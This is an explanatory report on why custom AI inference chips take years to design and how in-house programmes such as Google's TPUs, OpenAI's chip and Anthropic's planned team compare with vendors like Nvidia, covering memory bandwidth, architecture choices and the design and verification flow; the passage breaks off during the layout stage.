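# Custom AI inference chips: why they take years to design, and how in-house programmes have fared against chip vendors

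## What an inference chip is, and four ways to obtain one

Companies that run AI models at large scale, such as chatbot providers and makers of driver-assistance systems, can buy their chips or design their own. Most of the money goes to bought chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites estimates that graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for computer graphics, bring in roughly 80% of AI chip revenue, and that Nvidia alone will hold 70–75% of the market through the decade. Yet Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Tesla and OpenAI have all designed chips for their own use, and in August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, confirmed that it was assembling a chip team.

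Inference means running a trained model to get outputs from it, such as an answer to a question or the position of a cyclist in a camera picture. Training comes first and produces the model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over weeks of computing on many chips at once. During inference the weights stay fixed, and often somebody is waiting for the result. An accelerator is a chip built mainly for the arithmetic of neural networks, and many accelerators do both training and inference. Designers historically made inference systems by scaling down training systems, according to Ma and Patterson's *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). In January 2026, the two Google engineers knew of no GPU or Google accelerator meant solely for language-model inference.

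### The parts of an accelerator

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products. An accelerator therefore devotes much of its area to an array of multipliers. In one common arrangement, the systolic array, each multiplier holds a weight, multiplies it by an input from its neighbour, adds the product to a running sum and passes the sum along at the next clock tick. A 256 by 256 array has 65,536 multipliers. At a billion ticks a second, it can perform about 131 trillion operations per second (TOPS), counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation.

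TOPS is a peak rate that assumes every multiplier is busy at every tick. A big array falls short of that rate whenever a model's matrices do not divide evenly into blocks of the array's size. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes this weakness to two in-house accelerators, Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium.

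The multipliers also need a supply of numbers. SRAM, the small, fast memory on the chip itself, can keep up with them, but it takes up a lot of silicon. The rest of the data sits in external memory, which in data-centre chips is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips packaged beside the processor. Moving data over longer distances takes more energy. Patel and Singh quote representative figures for an older manufacturing process, in which fetching 64 bits from external memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. Ma and Patterson calculate that the price of HBM per gigabyte rose about 35% between 2023 and 2025. Two chip companies, Cerebras and Groq, tried to do without external memory by filling very large chips with SRAM, but language models grew too big to fit and both had to add external memory later.

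Large models do not fit on one chip, so accelerators exchange partial results over links. During training the messages are large, so the links need high bandwidth. When a model answers one user at a time, the messages are small and frequent, and Ma and Patterson argue that delay matters more than bandwidth.

Software has to map the model onto all this hardware. It splits the matrices across chips, schedules what sits in SRAM at each moment, and calls a kernel for each step. A kernel is a program that performs one operation of a model on a particular chip. Some of the hand-tuned kernels for OpenAI's chip run to about 3,000 lines, according to Shan and colleagues. The designer of a new chip starts without any of this software, while Nvidia's GPUs come with many years' worth of it.

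### Prefill, decode and camera frames

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its inference has two phases, which put very different loads on the same hardware. In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the prompt together. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it.

A rough calculation shows how much generating a token differs from prefill. Shan and colleagues put the peak speed of OpenAI's chip at 13.4 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and its memory bandwidth at 15.4 trillion bytes a second. A model with 70 billion weights of half a byte each takes up 35 gigabytes. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read every weight from memory, which takes about 2.3 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at two operations per weight, takes about 0.01 milliseconds, so the multipliers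 are idle more than 99% of the time. In prefill with a 1,000-token prompt, the chip reads the weights once and uses each of them a thousand times. The reading still takes about 2.3 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes about 10, so the multipliers limit the speed.

Patel and Singh express the same relation with the roofline model, a standard way of bounding a chip's speed:

attainable rate = min(*P*, *B* × *I*)

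Here *P* is the peak arithmetic rate, *B* is the memory bandwidth and *I* is the number of operations the workload performs per byte it reads. Arithmetic becomes the limit only when *I* exceeds *P*/*B*. For the chip in the example, *P*/*B* is about 870 operations per byte, while decode for a single user performs 4.

Operators narrow the gap by batching, which means serving many users with each reading of the weights. In the example, with a batch of roughly 220 users, the arithmetic would take about as long as the reading. Batching does not help with the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results that the model rereads for every new token, because each user's conversation has its own cache. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh put this cache at 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for one of about 128,000, which is more than all the weights in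 the example.

Under ordinary loads, arithmetic limits prefill and memory limits decode, but this rule fails at extreme prompt lengths and batch sizes. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, found in its modelling that memory bandwidth matters more for prefill when prompts are very short or very long. Its decode chip, which has less arithmetic capacity, fell behind a modelled Nvidia H100 at a batch size of 256. The mix of prompts and batch sizes can change after a chip is built, but its ratio of multipliers to memory bandwidth can't.

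A car's vision network makes different demands on a chip from either prefill or decode. Cameras deliver frames at a steady rate, so engineers know the load in advance. All the pixels of a frame arrive together, and the convolutional networks that carmakers used in the late 2010s apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. The chip therefore reuses each weight many times, as in prefill, but without needing a long prompt or many users. Unlike decode, the work does not involve producing an answer token by token or storing a growing cache. But each frame has a deadline, so the chip cannot wait to collect a batch, and it must work within the power and cooling that a car can spare. Tesla's first inference chip, developed from 2016 to 2019, was for this kind of work. A chip that suits it, with many multipliers and modest external memory, would be poor at decode.

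### Four ways to obtain chips

The simplest option is to buy from a dedicated vendor, a company whose main business is designing and selling chips. Nvidia and AMD choose the architecture, design the chips, and write the compilers and most of the kernels. The silicon comes from a foundry, a company such as TSMC or Samsung that manufactures chips designed by others. The buyer supplies the buildings, electricity and models.

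A user can also rent or buy chips from another company's in-house programme, in which that company designs chips, alone or with a partner, for its own products or data centres. Google and Amazon both let outsiders use their chips. Anthropic (2026) trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* describes an agreement under which Anthropic will get that additional capacity from 2027. The user need not design any hardware but must make its models run well on each kind of chip. This option also depends on the owner having capacity to spare. OpenAI has no plans to offer its chip to anyone else, and its head of hardware told Axios, in *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, that the company's own need was too great to imagine selling any.

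Many companies that want their own chip work with a design partner, a firm that turns a customer's architecture into a manufacturable chip. The standard example is Google's arrangement with Broadcom, in which Google owns the architecture and the software. According to Tom's Hardware, Broadcom converts the architecture into a physical layout and supplies the circuits for high-speed links, the power management and the packaging, and TSMC manufactures the chip. OpenAI and Broadcom divide the work in much the same way, and Celestica provides the boards and racks.

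Finally, a company can design almost everything itself, with its own engineers completing the layout and dealing directly with the foundry. A leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars, so practically no in-house programme has one. Most programmes also license ready-made circuit blocks, such as general-purpose processor cores and memory interfaces, because designing these afresh would take time and bring no advantage. Amazon has its own chip designers and has used TSMC, Marvell and Intel for its data-centre silicon, according to Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025). Anthropic was discussing manufacture with Samsung before it had committed to a design, according to *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026).

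Companies combine these approaches. When Anthropic announced its chip team, it said it would keep using hardware from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, Jayaprakash of Reuters reported.

### Reasons for and against designing one's own

The price of a bought chip includes the vendor's profit margin. A company that designs its own chips keeps some of that money, but if it has a partner, the partner takes a margin too. Shan and colleagues describe OpenAI as having swapped Nvidia's high margins for Broadcom's, which are lower but still high. The saving also has to cover the development cost, which is the one-off cost of a design before any chip is sold or used. Jayaprakash's industry sources put it at roughly half a billion dollars for an advanced AI chip. The more a company spends on chips, the smaller the percentage it has to save to recover that cost. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion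 on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a buyer that would need to save only about 0.1% of that total. A company that spends one billion dollars on chips would have to halve its bill to recover the same cost.

Shan and colleagues report that the supply of power to data centres limits OpenAI more than money or floor space does, and that the company therefore designed its chip for tokens per megawatt. A site that cannot get more power can serve more users only with more efficient chips.

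A custom chip can also fit its workload more closely. A general accelerator has features that a given user never needs, and these take up area and power. According to the trade publication All About Circuits, this is why chips tuned to language-model inference make better use of their hardware. SiliconANGLE adds that a bought chip may have slightly more or slightly less memory than a model requires. But models change while a chip is being developed, so a chip that closely fits today's model can be a bad fit by the time it arrives. OpenAI decided against separate chips for prefill and decode because the balance between input and output had shifted from one generation of models to the next. Shan and colleagues also insist that OpenAI's chip is a general one for inference, able to run other developers' models.

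Companies also hope that designing their own chips will make their supply more secure. Jayaprakash presents Anthropic's chip team as a response to a shortage of chips, although Anthropic said its aim was to make Claude run faster and more efficiently. Security of supply seems the weakest of the usual reasons, at least in the short run, because an in-house chip still needs a place in the foundry's schedule and usually HBM, the same inputs Nvidia's chips need. Patel and Singh cite a forecast by the International Energy Agency that HBM will stay scarce until at least the end of 2027.

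The main argument against a custom chip is risk. Shan and colleagues judge that first-generation chips are generally not competitive, though they regard OpenAI's as an exception. The large vendors now release new accelerators about once a year, so a late chip faces stronger competition than its designers planned for. A company with a good inference chip also still has to buy hardware for training, as OpenAI does. Patel and Singh conclude that custom chips win at large scale on stable, high-volume workloads, and that GPUs are the flexible default for everything else. Of these conditions, stability is the hardest to judge in advance.

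### Milestones, and what "design time" means

Chip projects pass a series of milestones, in this order:

1. Architecture freeze, the date after which the chip's main parts, sizes and number formats no longer change.
2. RTL, or register-transfer-level code, the text that defines the chip's logic. As engineers write it, others begin verification, which means checking before manufacture that the design does what its specification says. Layout turns the code into a geometric pattern for the silicon.
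3. Tape-out, when the team sends the finished design to the foundry.
4. First silicon, the first working samples that come back. Bring-up follows: getting the samples to start, run software and reach their intended speed.
5. Respin, a corrected design sent through manufacture again. Each numbered version of the chip is a stepping, typically A0 and then B0. A lucky project skips this milestone.
6. Volume ramp, the rise from samples to full production.

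The work is less orderly than the list. *GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in computer engineering, describes how the early placement of a chip's major blocks constrains its wiring, which determines whether signals arrive on time. A failure at any of these points can invalidate assumptions the architects made months earlier.

A chip's "design time" is only meaningful if its start and end milestones are stated. The usual figure for an advanced chip, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*, is two to three years from concept to tape-out, which excludes everything from first silicon onwards. OpenAI (2026) counts nine months for its chip, from initial design to tape-out. Shan and colleagues count about sixteen months to the same tape-out because they start from the hiring of the team, and they expect most production at the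 end of 2027, about three and a half years after that start. These figures can all be right because they cover different periods. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Anthropic's engineers reportedly estimate that Claude could shorten chip design relative to Nvidia and AMD, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026) notes that the comparison uses estimates of those companies' workflows rather than measured times from equivalent projects.

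## Fixing the architecture years before the chip runs

A chip's designers choose the sizes of its main parts long before anyone knows which models it will run. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) puts the time to design, manufacture and deploy an accelerator at two to three years. *ML*, a 2024 talk by Jouppi about the same family of chips, allowed more than a year for design, more than a year for deployment and more than six years of use, so a design begun in early 2026 could still be running models in 2034. When architects freeze the architecture, they fix its quantities based on guesses about the workload. According to SemiAnalysis, these guesses include memory access patterns, matrix dimensions, how often the chip can reuse data, and how much arithmetic there will be relative to network traffic.

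### What the freeze settles

The multiplier array is a physical grid whose dimensions software cannot change. *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zhang, Huda and colleagues, 2022) describes how poorly EfficientNet, an image-recognition network, fits such a grid. EfficientNet replaces ordinary convolutions with a two-part version that needs eight to nine times less arithmetic. One part, the depthwise convolution, applies a small filter to each channel of the picture separately. With a 3 by 3 filter and the usual way of laying out the work, it can occupy at most 9 of the 128 rows in a TPU v3 array, so more than 90% of the multipliers sit idle while it runs.

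The circuits inside each multiplier accept particular number formats. By Jouppi and colleagues' figures, Google's TPU v5p from 2023 performs 459 trillion operations a second with either 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Ironwood, from 2025, runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Software can convert a model to whichever formats the chip supports, at some risk to accuracy. Jouppi mentions that subtle problems with such a conversion delayed one Google model by months.

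SRAM competes with the multipliers for area, and it has shrunk much less than logic as manufacturing has improved. Between TPU v2 in 2017 and Ironwood, the peak 16-bit arithmetic speed of Google's training chips rose fiftyfold, while their main on-chip memory grew only fourfold. Designers also commit to a type of external memory as well as an amount. Ma and Patterson list 1,024 pins for an HBM3E stack and 2,048 for an HBM4 stack, so a chip with connections for the older type cannot simply switch to the newer one. The stacks also sit along the processor's edge, which limits how many fit. Capacity is a little more flexible. TPU v3 had twice as much memory per stack as TPU v2, although the team could make only limited changes to the logic.

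Links between chips also need space at the chip's edge, and their number determines how a data centre can wire the chips together. TPU v2 has four links, which suit a two-dimensional grid, while TPU v4 has six, for a three-dimensional one. Ma and Patterson recall that before large language models, inference in data centres usually ran on a single chip. Designers of inference chips therefore had little reason to include fast links.

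A chip's power limit determines how it must be cooled, and therefore where it can be installed. Google's designers made this point in "Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i" (2021), which McLellan (2021) summarises in *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs* for Cadence, a maker of chip-design software. The 75-watt TPU v1 and the 280-watt TPU v2 were air-cooled, but the 450-watt TPU v3 needed liquid cooling, which makes sense only across several adjacent racks. Training supercomputers already fill adjacent racks. Inference chips, however, have to go into data centres around the world, many without liquid cooling, so the designers concluded that these chips should be air-cooled.

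Software still divides the work among these parts and sets how many requests to batch. It can also fuse operations into one kernel, which keeps intermediate results on the chip, whereas separate kernels normally write them to external memory and read them back. Since TPU v4, Google's compiler has also been able to make a chip's two cores behave like one larger core.

Adapting a new model to hardware that does not suit it takes time. *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (2026) describes how engineers do it. They look for mismatches, write adapters, map unsupported operations to existing libraries or write new kernels, check the numerical results, and fit everything back into the serving system. They repeat this for each new combination of model, chip and software version.

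### Operations per byte

The two most important numbers fixed in the architecture are peak arithmetic throughput and memory bandwidth. Their ratio, *P*/*B* in the roofline formula, is the number of operations a chip can perform in the time it takes to read one byte from memory.

An illustrative chip with a peak of 1,000 TOPS and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second has a ratio of 250 operations per byte. Suppose it runs a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, with 100 billion weights of one byte each. Every decoding step reads 100 gigabytes, which takes 25 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one request is 200 billion operations and takes 0.2 milliseconds. The chip therefore needs about 125 simultaneous requests to keep its multipliers as busy as its memory.

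The same reasoning gives a general formula for the number of requests, *n*:

*n* = (*P*/*B*) × *b* / (2*f*)

Here *b* is the number of bytes per weight and *f* is the fraction of the weights that each token uses, which is 1 for a dense model. The size of the model cancels out. A model twice as large takes twice as long per step but needs the same batch size to fill the multipliers.

The formula ignores all memory traffic except the weights, and that omission can matter a great deal. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and each layer adds 2,048 two-byte numbers to the key-value cache for every token, so a 4,000-token conversation needs a cache of 1.3 gigabytes. If each request on the illustrative chip had a cache of that size, reading it would take about 0.33 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for the arithmetic. No batch size would then keep the multipliers fully busy, because each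 added request would add more memory time than arithmetic time. For this model, the two times would be equal at a cache of 0.8 gigabytes per request.

Jouppi and colleagues give the peak rates and bandwidths of Google's training chips, from which one can calculate how the ratio has changed:

| Chip | Year | Peak at 16 bits (trillion operations/s) | HBM bandwidth (terabytes/s) | Operations per byte |
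|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 46 | 0.70 | 66 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | 0.90 | 137 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | 1.20 | 229 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | 2.77 | 166 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 7.30 | 316 |

With 8-bit numbers, Ironwood's ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth is 632. Nvidia's GPUs have also gained arithmetic faster than bandwidth. Ma and Patterson report that their 64-bit arithmetic throughput grew 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their bandwidth grew 17-fold. Arithmetic is cheaper to add than bandwidth, but decode can use the extra arithmetic only if the operator can assemble ever larger batches.

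### When the model changes

With 128 gigabytes of memory, the illustrative chip could hold the 100-gigabyte model and 28 gigabytes of caches, but the models may have changed by the time it enters service.

If the new model has 400 billion one-byte weights, memory capacity is the first limit it hits, because the weights need at least four chips. The links between those chips determine how much delay the split adds. When software splits every matrix four ways, each chip still reads its share in 25 milliseconds, but the chips typically have to combine partial results twice per layer, or 200 times per token in a 100-layer model. At 10 microseconds each, these exchanges add a tolerable 2 milliseconds, but at 100 microseconds they add 20 and nearly double the time per token. Software could instead give each chip a consecutive block of layers, which takes only a few exchanges, but each token would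 have to pass through the four chips in turn, taking 100 milliseconds.

A mixture-of-experts model exposes a different weakness. It divides part of each layer into many small networks, called experts (256 in DeepSeek-V3), and sends each token to only a few of them. Suppose the model still has 100 billion weights but each token uses 10 billion. A single user gets tokens ten times as fast as before, because the chip reads only 10 gigabytes per token. But in a large batch, the tokens go to different experts, so the chip has to read nearly all the weights, which again takes 25 milliseconds. Each request needs only a tenth of the arithmetic, so the chip needs about 1,250 requests to fill its multipliers. The 28 gigabytes left for caches would give each request 22 megabytes, compared with 224 for the dense model's 125 requests, so the chip has too little memory to keep all its multipliers busy.

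The effect of 4-bit numbers differs between prefill and decode. If the chip's multipliers accept only 8-bit numbers, software can still store the weights in 4 bits and expand them on the chip. The weights then take up 50 gigabytes and a decoding step takes 12.5 milliseconds, so decode for a small batch runs twice as fast. Prefill runs no faster, because a 1,000-token prompt still needs about 200 milliseconds of arithmetic. Multipliers that handled 4-bit numbers at double speed would cut that to 100.

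A chip that gave up multipliers for more memory to improve decode would have too few of them for diffusion models. These models generate a whole output at once and then refine it over several passes, and according to Ma and Patterson, they increase only the demand for arithmetic.

### How fast the workloads change

The "Ten Lessons" paper estimated that neural networks grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year in both memory and computation. At that rate, using the lead times in Jouppi's talk, a model would be 2.25 times as large after two years of design and deployment, and about 26 times as large after six more years of service. Memory per chip has grown more slowly, rising twelvefold in the eight years from TPU v2 to Ironwood. Jouppi advised against scrimping on memory, because adding more raises the initial cost but keeps the chip useful for much longer.

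That growth rate was already in dispute in 2021. McLellan had seen much higher rates, up to 40 times a year for some models. Jouppi's 2024 slides, using data from the research group Epoch, show models growing tenfold a year, and *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) gives the same rate. These rates probably measure different things, since a company's everyday production models need not grow as fast as the largest published ones. But a designer who planned for 2.25-fold growth over two years and got hundredfold growth could only respond by using more chips per model.

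The kinds of model have changed as well. In 2016, multilayer perceptrons, the simplest type of neural network, made up 61% of Google's workload, Jouppi and colleagues report. Transformers, the type behind today's language models, reached 21% within 15 months of the paper that introduced them, 60% by 2022 and 74% in 2026. Recurrent networks, once the standard for language, have almost disappeared. The broad category has become steadier, and most of the recent change has been within it. Ma and Patterson's list from January 2026 includes mixtures of experts, long contexts, and reasoning models that produce many intermediate tokens before answering. All of these need more memory capacity and bandwidth. *FengHuang* (2025), a proposal for managing accelerator memory, also reports pressure on capacity. *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* adds that serving software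 written for one model family may fail on another that uses a different attention method, cache layout or number format.

Chips now being designed may outlast even the assumption that weights stay fixed during inference. *Mutable Inference* (2026) proposes an accelerator for models that keep learning while they answer. The accelerator does the learning on multipliers that prediction leaves idle, and on one test model it matched the throughput of prediction alone while keeping 99.3% of the quality benefit. But it needs circuits that current chips lack, including support for several versions of each layer's weights. Ma and Patterson suggest storing weights in stacks of flash memory with ten times the capacity of HBM. Flash wears out with repeated writing, so their idea depends on weights that rarely change, and a team that committed to it today would risk building a chip unsuited to models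 that learn as they run.

A shorter lead time would make these guesses easier. According to DIGITIMES, Google's Jeff Dean has acknowledged that timelines of two years or more make it hard to respond to new needs, and the company aims to use AI design tools to cut them to six to nine months.

### Specialised and general designs

Designers can also respond to uncertainty by making the chip less specialised. When Google was planning its first TPU, Jouppi proposed a hardwired unit for convolutions, which would have been more efficient for image recognition. The idea was dropped after a day because convolutions kept changing in size and type. Image recognition was an early use of the chip, but after a couple of years it was only a small part of the chip's work. Jouppi concluded that it was better to give up the last 10–20% of optimisation than to have an obsolete accelerator after a year. In *The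 Magnificent Seven Challenges and Opportunities in Domain-Specific Accelerator Design*, Neuman, Plancher and Janapa Reddi (2024) call the opposite habit "widgetism", which means picking one slow algorithm, building hardware for it, and repeating. They recommend accelerating operations that many tasks share.

Designing a chip for many models may sacrifice more efficiency than Jouppi's figure indicates. Zhang and colleagues used an automated search to design inference chips. In simulation, chips designed for a single model averaged 3.7 times the performance per watt of TPU v3, while a chip designed for a whole set of models averaged 2.4 times, which suggests that generality sacrificed about a third of the possible efficiency. Their largest gain, 6.4-fold, was on EfficientNet, a convolutional network. By 2026 convolutional networks made up a smaller share of Google's workload than diffusion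 models did, so a chip built for EfficientNet would have had to recoup its cost quickly.

The block diagram of Google's programmable TPU v2 still describes every training TPU up to Ironwood, and Google's engineers had most of it in place before the transformer paper came out. The SparseCore, which takes up about 5% of the chip's area, began as a unit for the large lookup tables in recommendation models and now also helps with communication between chips and with decode. This account comes from Jouppi and colleagues, who are describing their own company's product. Google kept the arrangement of the parts but chose new sizes, number formats and memory for each generation, so this record does not show that any single chip could have served for a decade.

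In April 2026 Google moved some way towards specialisation when *Our eighth generation TPUs* announced one chip for training and another for inference. Futurum Group's *Google Splits Its TPU Line to Enter the Era of Agentic Silicon* calls this the first such split, although Google had built inference chips before, including TPU v1 and TPUv4i. The new inference chip has three times as much SRAM. Creative Strategies' *Google’s TPU Strategy Offers a Clearer View of the Next AI Bottleneck* interprets the split as a judgment that one general design would serve the two workloads less efficiently. Both chips remain programmable, and OpenAI likewise chose a general inference design for its own chip.

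Etched, a startup founded in 2022, made a much narrower bet by designing a chip only for transformers. It announced the chip, Sohu, in 2024 and claimed that a server with eight of them would generate more than 500,000 tokens a second on a 70-billion-weight Llama model, about 20 times as many as eight Nvidia H100s. Transformers did come to dominate, as Etched had forecast, but the company no longer presents its product as a transformer-only chip. Kleiner Perkins, an investor in Etched, writes that the thesis expanded to inference more broadly. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) describes a system for both prefill and decode that combines HBM with SRAM and runs its multipliers at less than half the usual voltage so that they can stay busy without overheating.

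The Next Web's *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M with backing from Jane Street* (2026) reports that Etched's systems run DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and Mamba, which is not a transformer. Mamba also relies heavily on matrix multiplication, so running it does not by itself prove that Etched redesigned the chip. The trading firm Jane Street, which is also a backer, has since taken delivery of the first rack and runs production work on it, according to Kleiner Perkins. eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* pointed out that Etched had published no third-party benchmark results when it announced its working silicon in June. The 2024 speed claim therefore remains unproven, and Etched no longer relies on the transformer-only idea.

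Groq bet on memory rather than on a type of model. Its chips kept everything in SRAM, which avoids the wait for external memory and makes timing predictable. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) describes this class of chip as built for predictable, low-latency token generation. The weakness is capacity. With an illustrative quarter of a gigabyte of SRAM per chip, the 100-gigabyte model would need 400 chips before storing any conversations. Ma and Patterson consider the approach plausible for when Groq was founded, about a decade ago, but by January 2026 Groq had added external memory. SRAM alone proved insufficient, but Groq was right about its value for decode. Google's new inference chip has more of it, and Etched designed its hybrid memory to approach SRAM speeds while keeping the capacity of HBM.

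### Vendors, in-house teams and early commitment

Nvidia and AMD also have to freeze their designs early, but they arguably bear the risk better because they sell to many customers. If a chip suits one company's next model badly, another company may still want it, whereas an in-house chip may have only one user. This advantage applies to large vendors with broad products. It helped Groq much less, because the same growth in language models affected all its potential customers at once. Google's own workloads are varied enough to give it some of the same protection. Around 2019 and 2020 they were spread fairly evenly over several types of network, so no single change in model design could have made its chips useless.

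In-house teams may know what their own company will run next, but not what it will run many years ahead. TPU v2 was well under way in May 2016 and in service a year later, before Google's own researchers published the transformer. Jouppi says in his slides that Google does not know what models will be like in two to eight years. Vendors can also learn about coming models from their customers. Etched, for example, said it made design decisions together with leading AI companies and cloud providers.

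The in-house team's better advantage is that its company can change the model to suit the chip. After depthwise convolutions ran poorly on TPUs, a later network, EfficientNet-X, went back to ordinary convolutions in some layers and gained both accuracy and speed. Jouppi also recommends altering models to keep their accuracy in narrower number formats. Jouppi and colleagues add that Google can tune its models before a new TPU comes out, whereas outside developers can start only after a vendor's release. Nvidia has a similar advantage, since developers have good reason to design models that run well on the most common hardware.

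Smaller teams also get fewer chances to correct a wrong guess. TPU v3's logic changed little from TPU v2's because most of Google's designers were still busy getting TPU v2 working when v3 was due. A company that buys chips avoids this problem because it can test finished products on its current models before it orders. It only has to predict its needs for the years the chips will be in service.

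## From specification to a finished design

Once architects have settled a chip's main quantities, other engineers turn them into a pattern that a foundry can manufacture. They do this with electronic design automation (EDA) software, most of which comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides a chip project into thirteen stages, from the first plan to volume production, and notes that many of them overlap and repeat. The table covers the work up to tape-out. Companies rarely publish how long each step takes, so the months shown only illustrate how the work might fit into a 21-month project.

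| Step | Input | Output | Months | What sends work back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance modelling | Expected workloads; targets for speed, power and cost | Specification, with a size and bandwidth for each block | 1–4 | A block that cannot meet its target |
| RTL and licensed blocks | Specification | Code for the whole chip | 3–14 | Gaps or changes in the specification |
| Verification | Code, specification, test plan | Corrected code; record of what the tests covered | 4–20 | Any wrong result |
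| Synthesis | Code; the foundry's library of gates | List of gates and their connections | 8–16 | Logic that is too slow or too large |
| Placement and wiring | List of gates; the foundry's rules | Layout | 9–19 | Crowded wiring; blocks too far apart |
| Timing and power checks | Layout | List of violations | 10–20 | Late signals; sagging voltage |
| Sign-off | Finished layout | File for the foundry | 19–21 | Any remaining violation |

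### Modelling and code

A performance model is a program that simulates the chip's main blocks and the traffic between them. Before the architecture freeze, architects run workloads on it, vary the size of each unit and the width of each connection, and look for the changes that gain the most speed. The model leaves out most of the circuit detail, so architects can compare many designs quickly, but its results can be wrong. If the finished code for a block produces a larger circuit than the architects assumed in the model, they have to shrink something else or accept a larger chip.

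Engineers write RTL mostly in a language called SystemVerilog. The code specifies what each register, a tiny memory on the chip, will hold after every tick of the clock. The code for one multiplier in a systolic array is short because the multiplier does the same thing at every tick. The control logic around the array is harder to write because it has to handle cases such as two blocks requesting the SRAM at the same moment, or a buffer being full. If the specification does not cover such a case, the designer has to ask the architects.

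Wong and colleagues estimate that only about 20–30% of the RTL in most large modern chips is new. The rest comes from the company's earlier designs or from suppliers. Arm sells processor cores, and Synopsys sells controllers for memory and for PCIe, the standard connection between an accelerator and its host computer. A company that wrote its own PCIe controller would need a dedicated team to design it and prove that it follows the standard. Licensing a tested controller costs a fraction as much, but the buyer still has to check that it works with the new chip's clocks, power modes and traffic.

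### Why verification takes so much of the effort

Verification engineers work mostly by simulation. Their software feeds inputs to the RTL, while a separate reference model calculates what the outputs should be. Nobody can think of every awkward case, so the engineers define which inputs are legal and let the software generate millions of random ones. They then measure coverage by checking which lines of code ran, which signals changed, and whether particular situations occurred, such as two simultaneous writes to the same address. According to Wong and colleagues, about 90% of the test cases are completed quickly, but the remaining 10% can take weeks of writing tests for specific situations.

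Random tests sample only a tiny part of what a chip can do. A block with 100 one-bit registers has 2^100 possible states, or about 10^30. At a billion states a second, a computer would need some 40 trillion years to visit them all, and a large accelerator has millions of registers. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a property holds in every state the block can reach. It works well on control logic but runs out of time or memory on wide arithmetic circuits, which accelerators are full of.

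Blocks that work correctly on their own can still fail together. Suppose a link controller accepts a message only when a buffer is free, while the multiplier array frees its buffer only when the next message has arrived. Each follows its specification, but once the buffers fill, both wait forever. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how such interactions can also involve firmware, power behaviour and workloads, and how a product can fail even though every block is correct and the software started normally before manufacture.

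Finding these faults requires long runs of real software, and simulation is too slow for that. Engineers therefore use emulators, which are large arrays of reprogrammable chips configured to reproduce the new design's logic. An emulator runs at about 50 megahertz, roughly a thousand times as fast as simulation. One second of work on a one-gigahertz chip takes 20 seconds on an emulator and more than five hours in simulation. Neuchips, a young Taiwanese company, saw the same ratio on its inference chip. *Creating an AI Accelerator Chip in 18 Months with Neuchips* (Wei, Chen and Collins, 2022) reports that emulation cut full-chip runs from two weeks to about 20 minutes.

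Teams also test so much because errors are expensive to correct after manufacture. A fault in the silicon may require new masks, the stencils used to print the circuit. For an advanced chip, these cost tens of millions of dollars and add months to the schedule.

Estimates of verification's share of the work differ because they count different things. Participants in a 2026 survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group put it at 49% of project time on average, close to the 53% that Semiconductor Engineering's *The Weather Report* gives for 2018. Wong and colleagues put it at up to 70% of total effort. Staffing figures from the 2022 survey, in Siemens' *Part 8*, help explain the gap. Projects had about as many verification engineers as designers, and the designers spent 49% of their time on verification, so verification took up roughly three-quarters of the two groups' combined hours. Including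 layout engineers' hours would lower that share. The share also varies widely between projects. Those that mostly combine tested blocks need little verification, while processor projects may employ five verification engineers for each designer.

### From code to layout

Synthesis software translates the RTL into logic gates, which it chooses from a library of predesigned cells. A library for an advanced process contains tens of thousands of cells because each gate comes in several sizes and speeds. The stronger, faster versions leak more power. Another program then proves that the gates do exactly what the RTL specifies, and engineers repeat this proof after every later change.

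Next, engineers place the large parts, such as the SRAM and the links. Software then arranges millions of gates around them, builds the network that carries the clock signal, and wires everything together. A high-performance AI processor can have 19 layers of metal wiring. Where too many wires would cross one area, the software spreads the gates out, which makes some connections longer.

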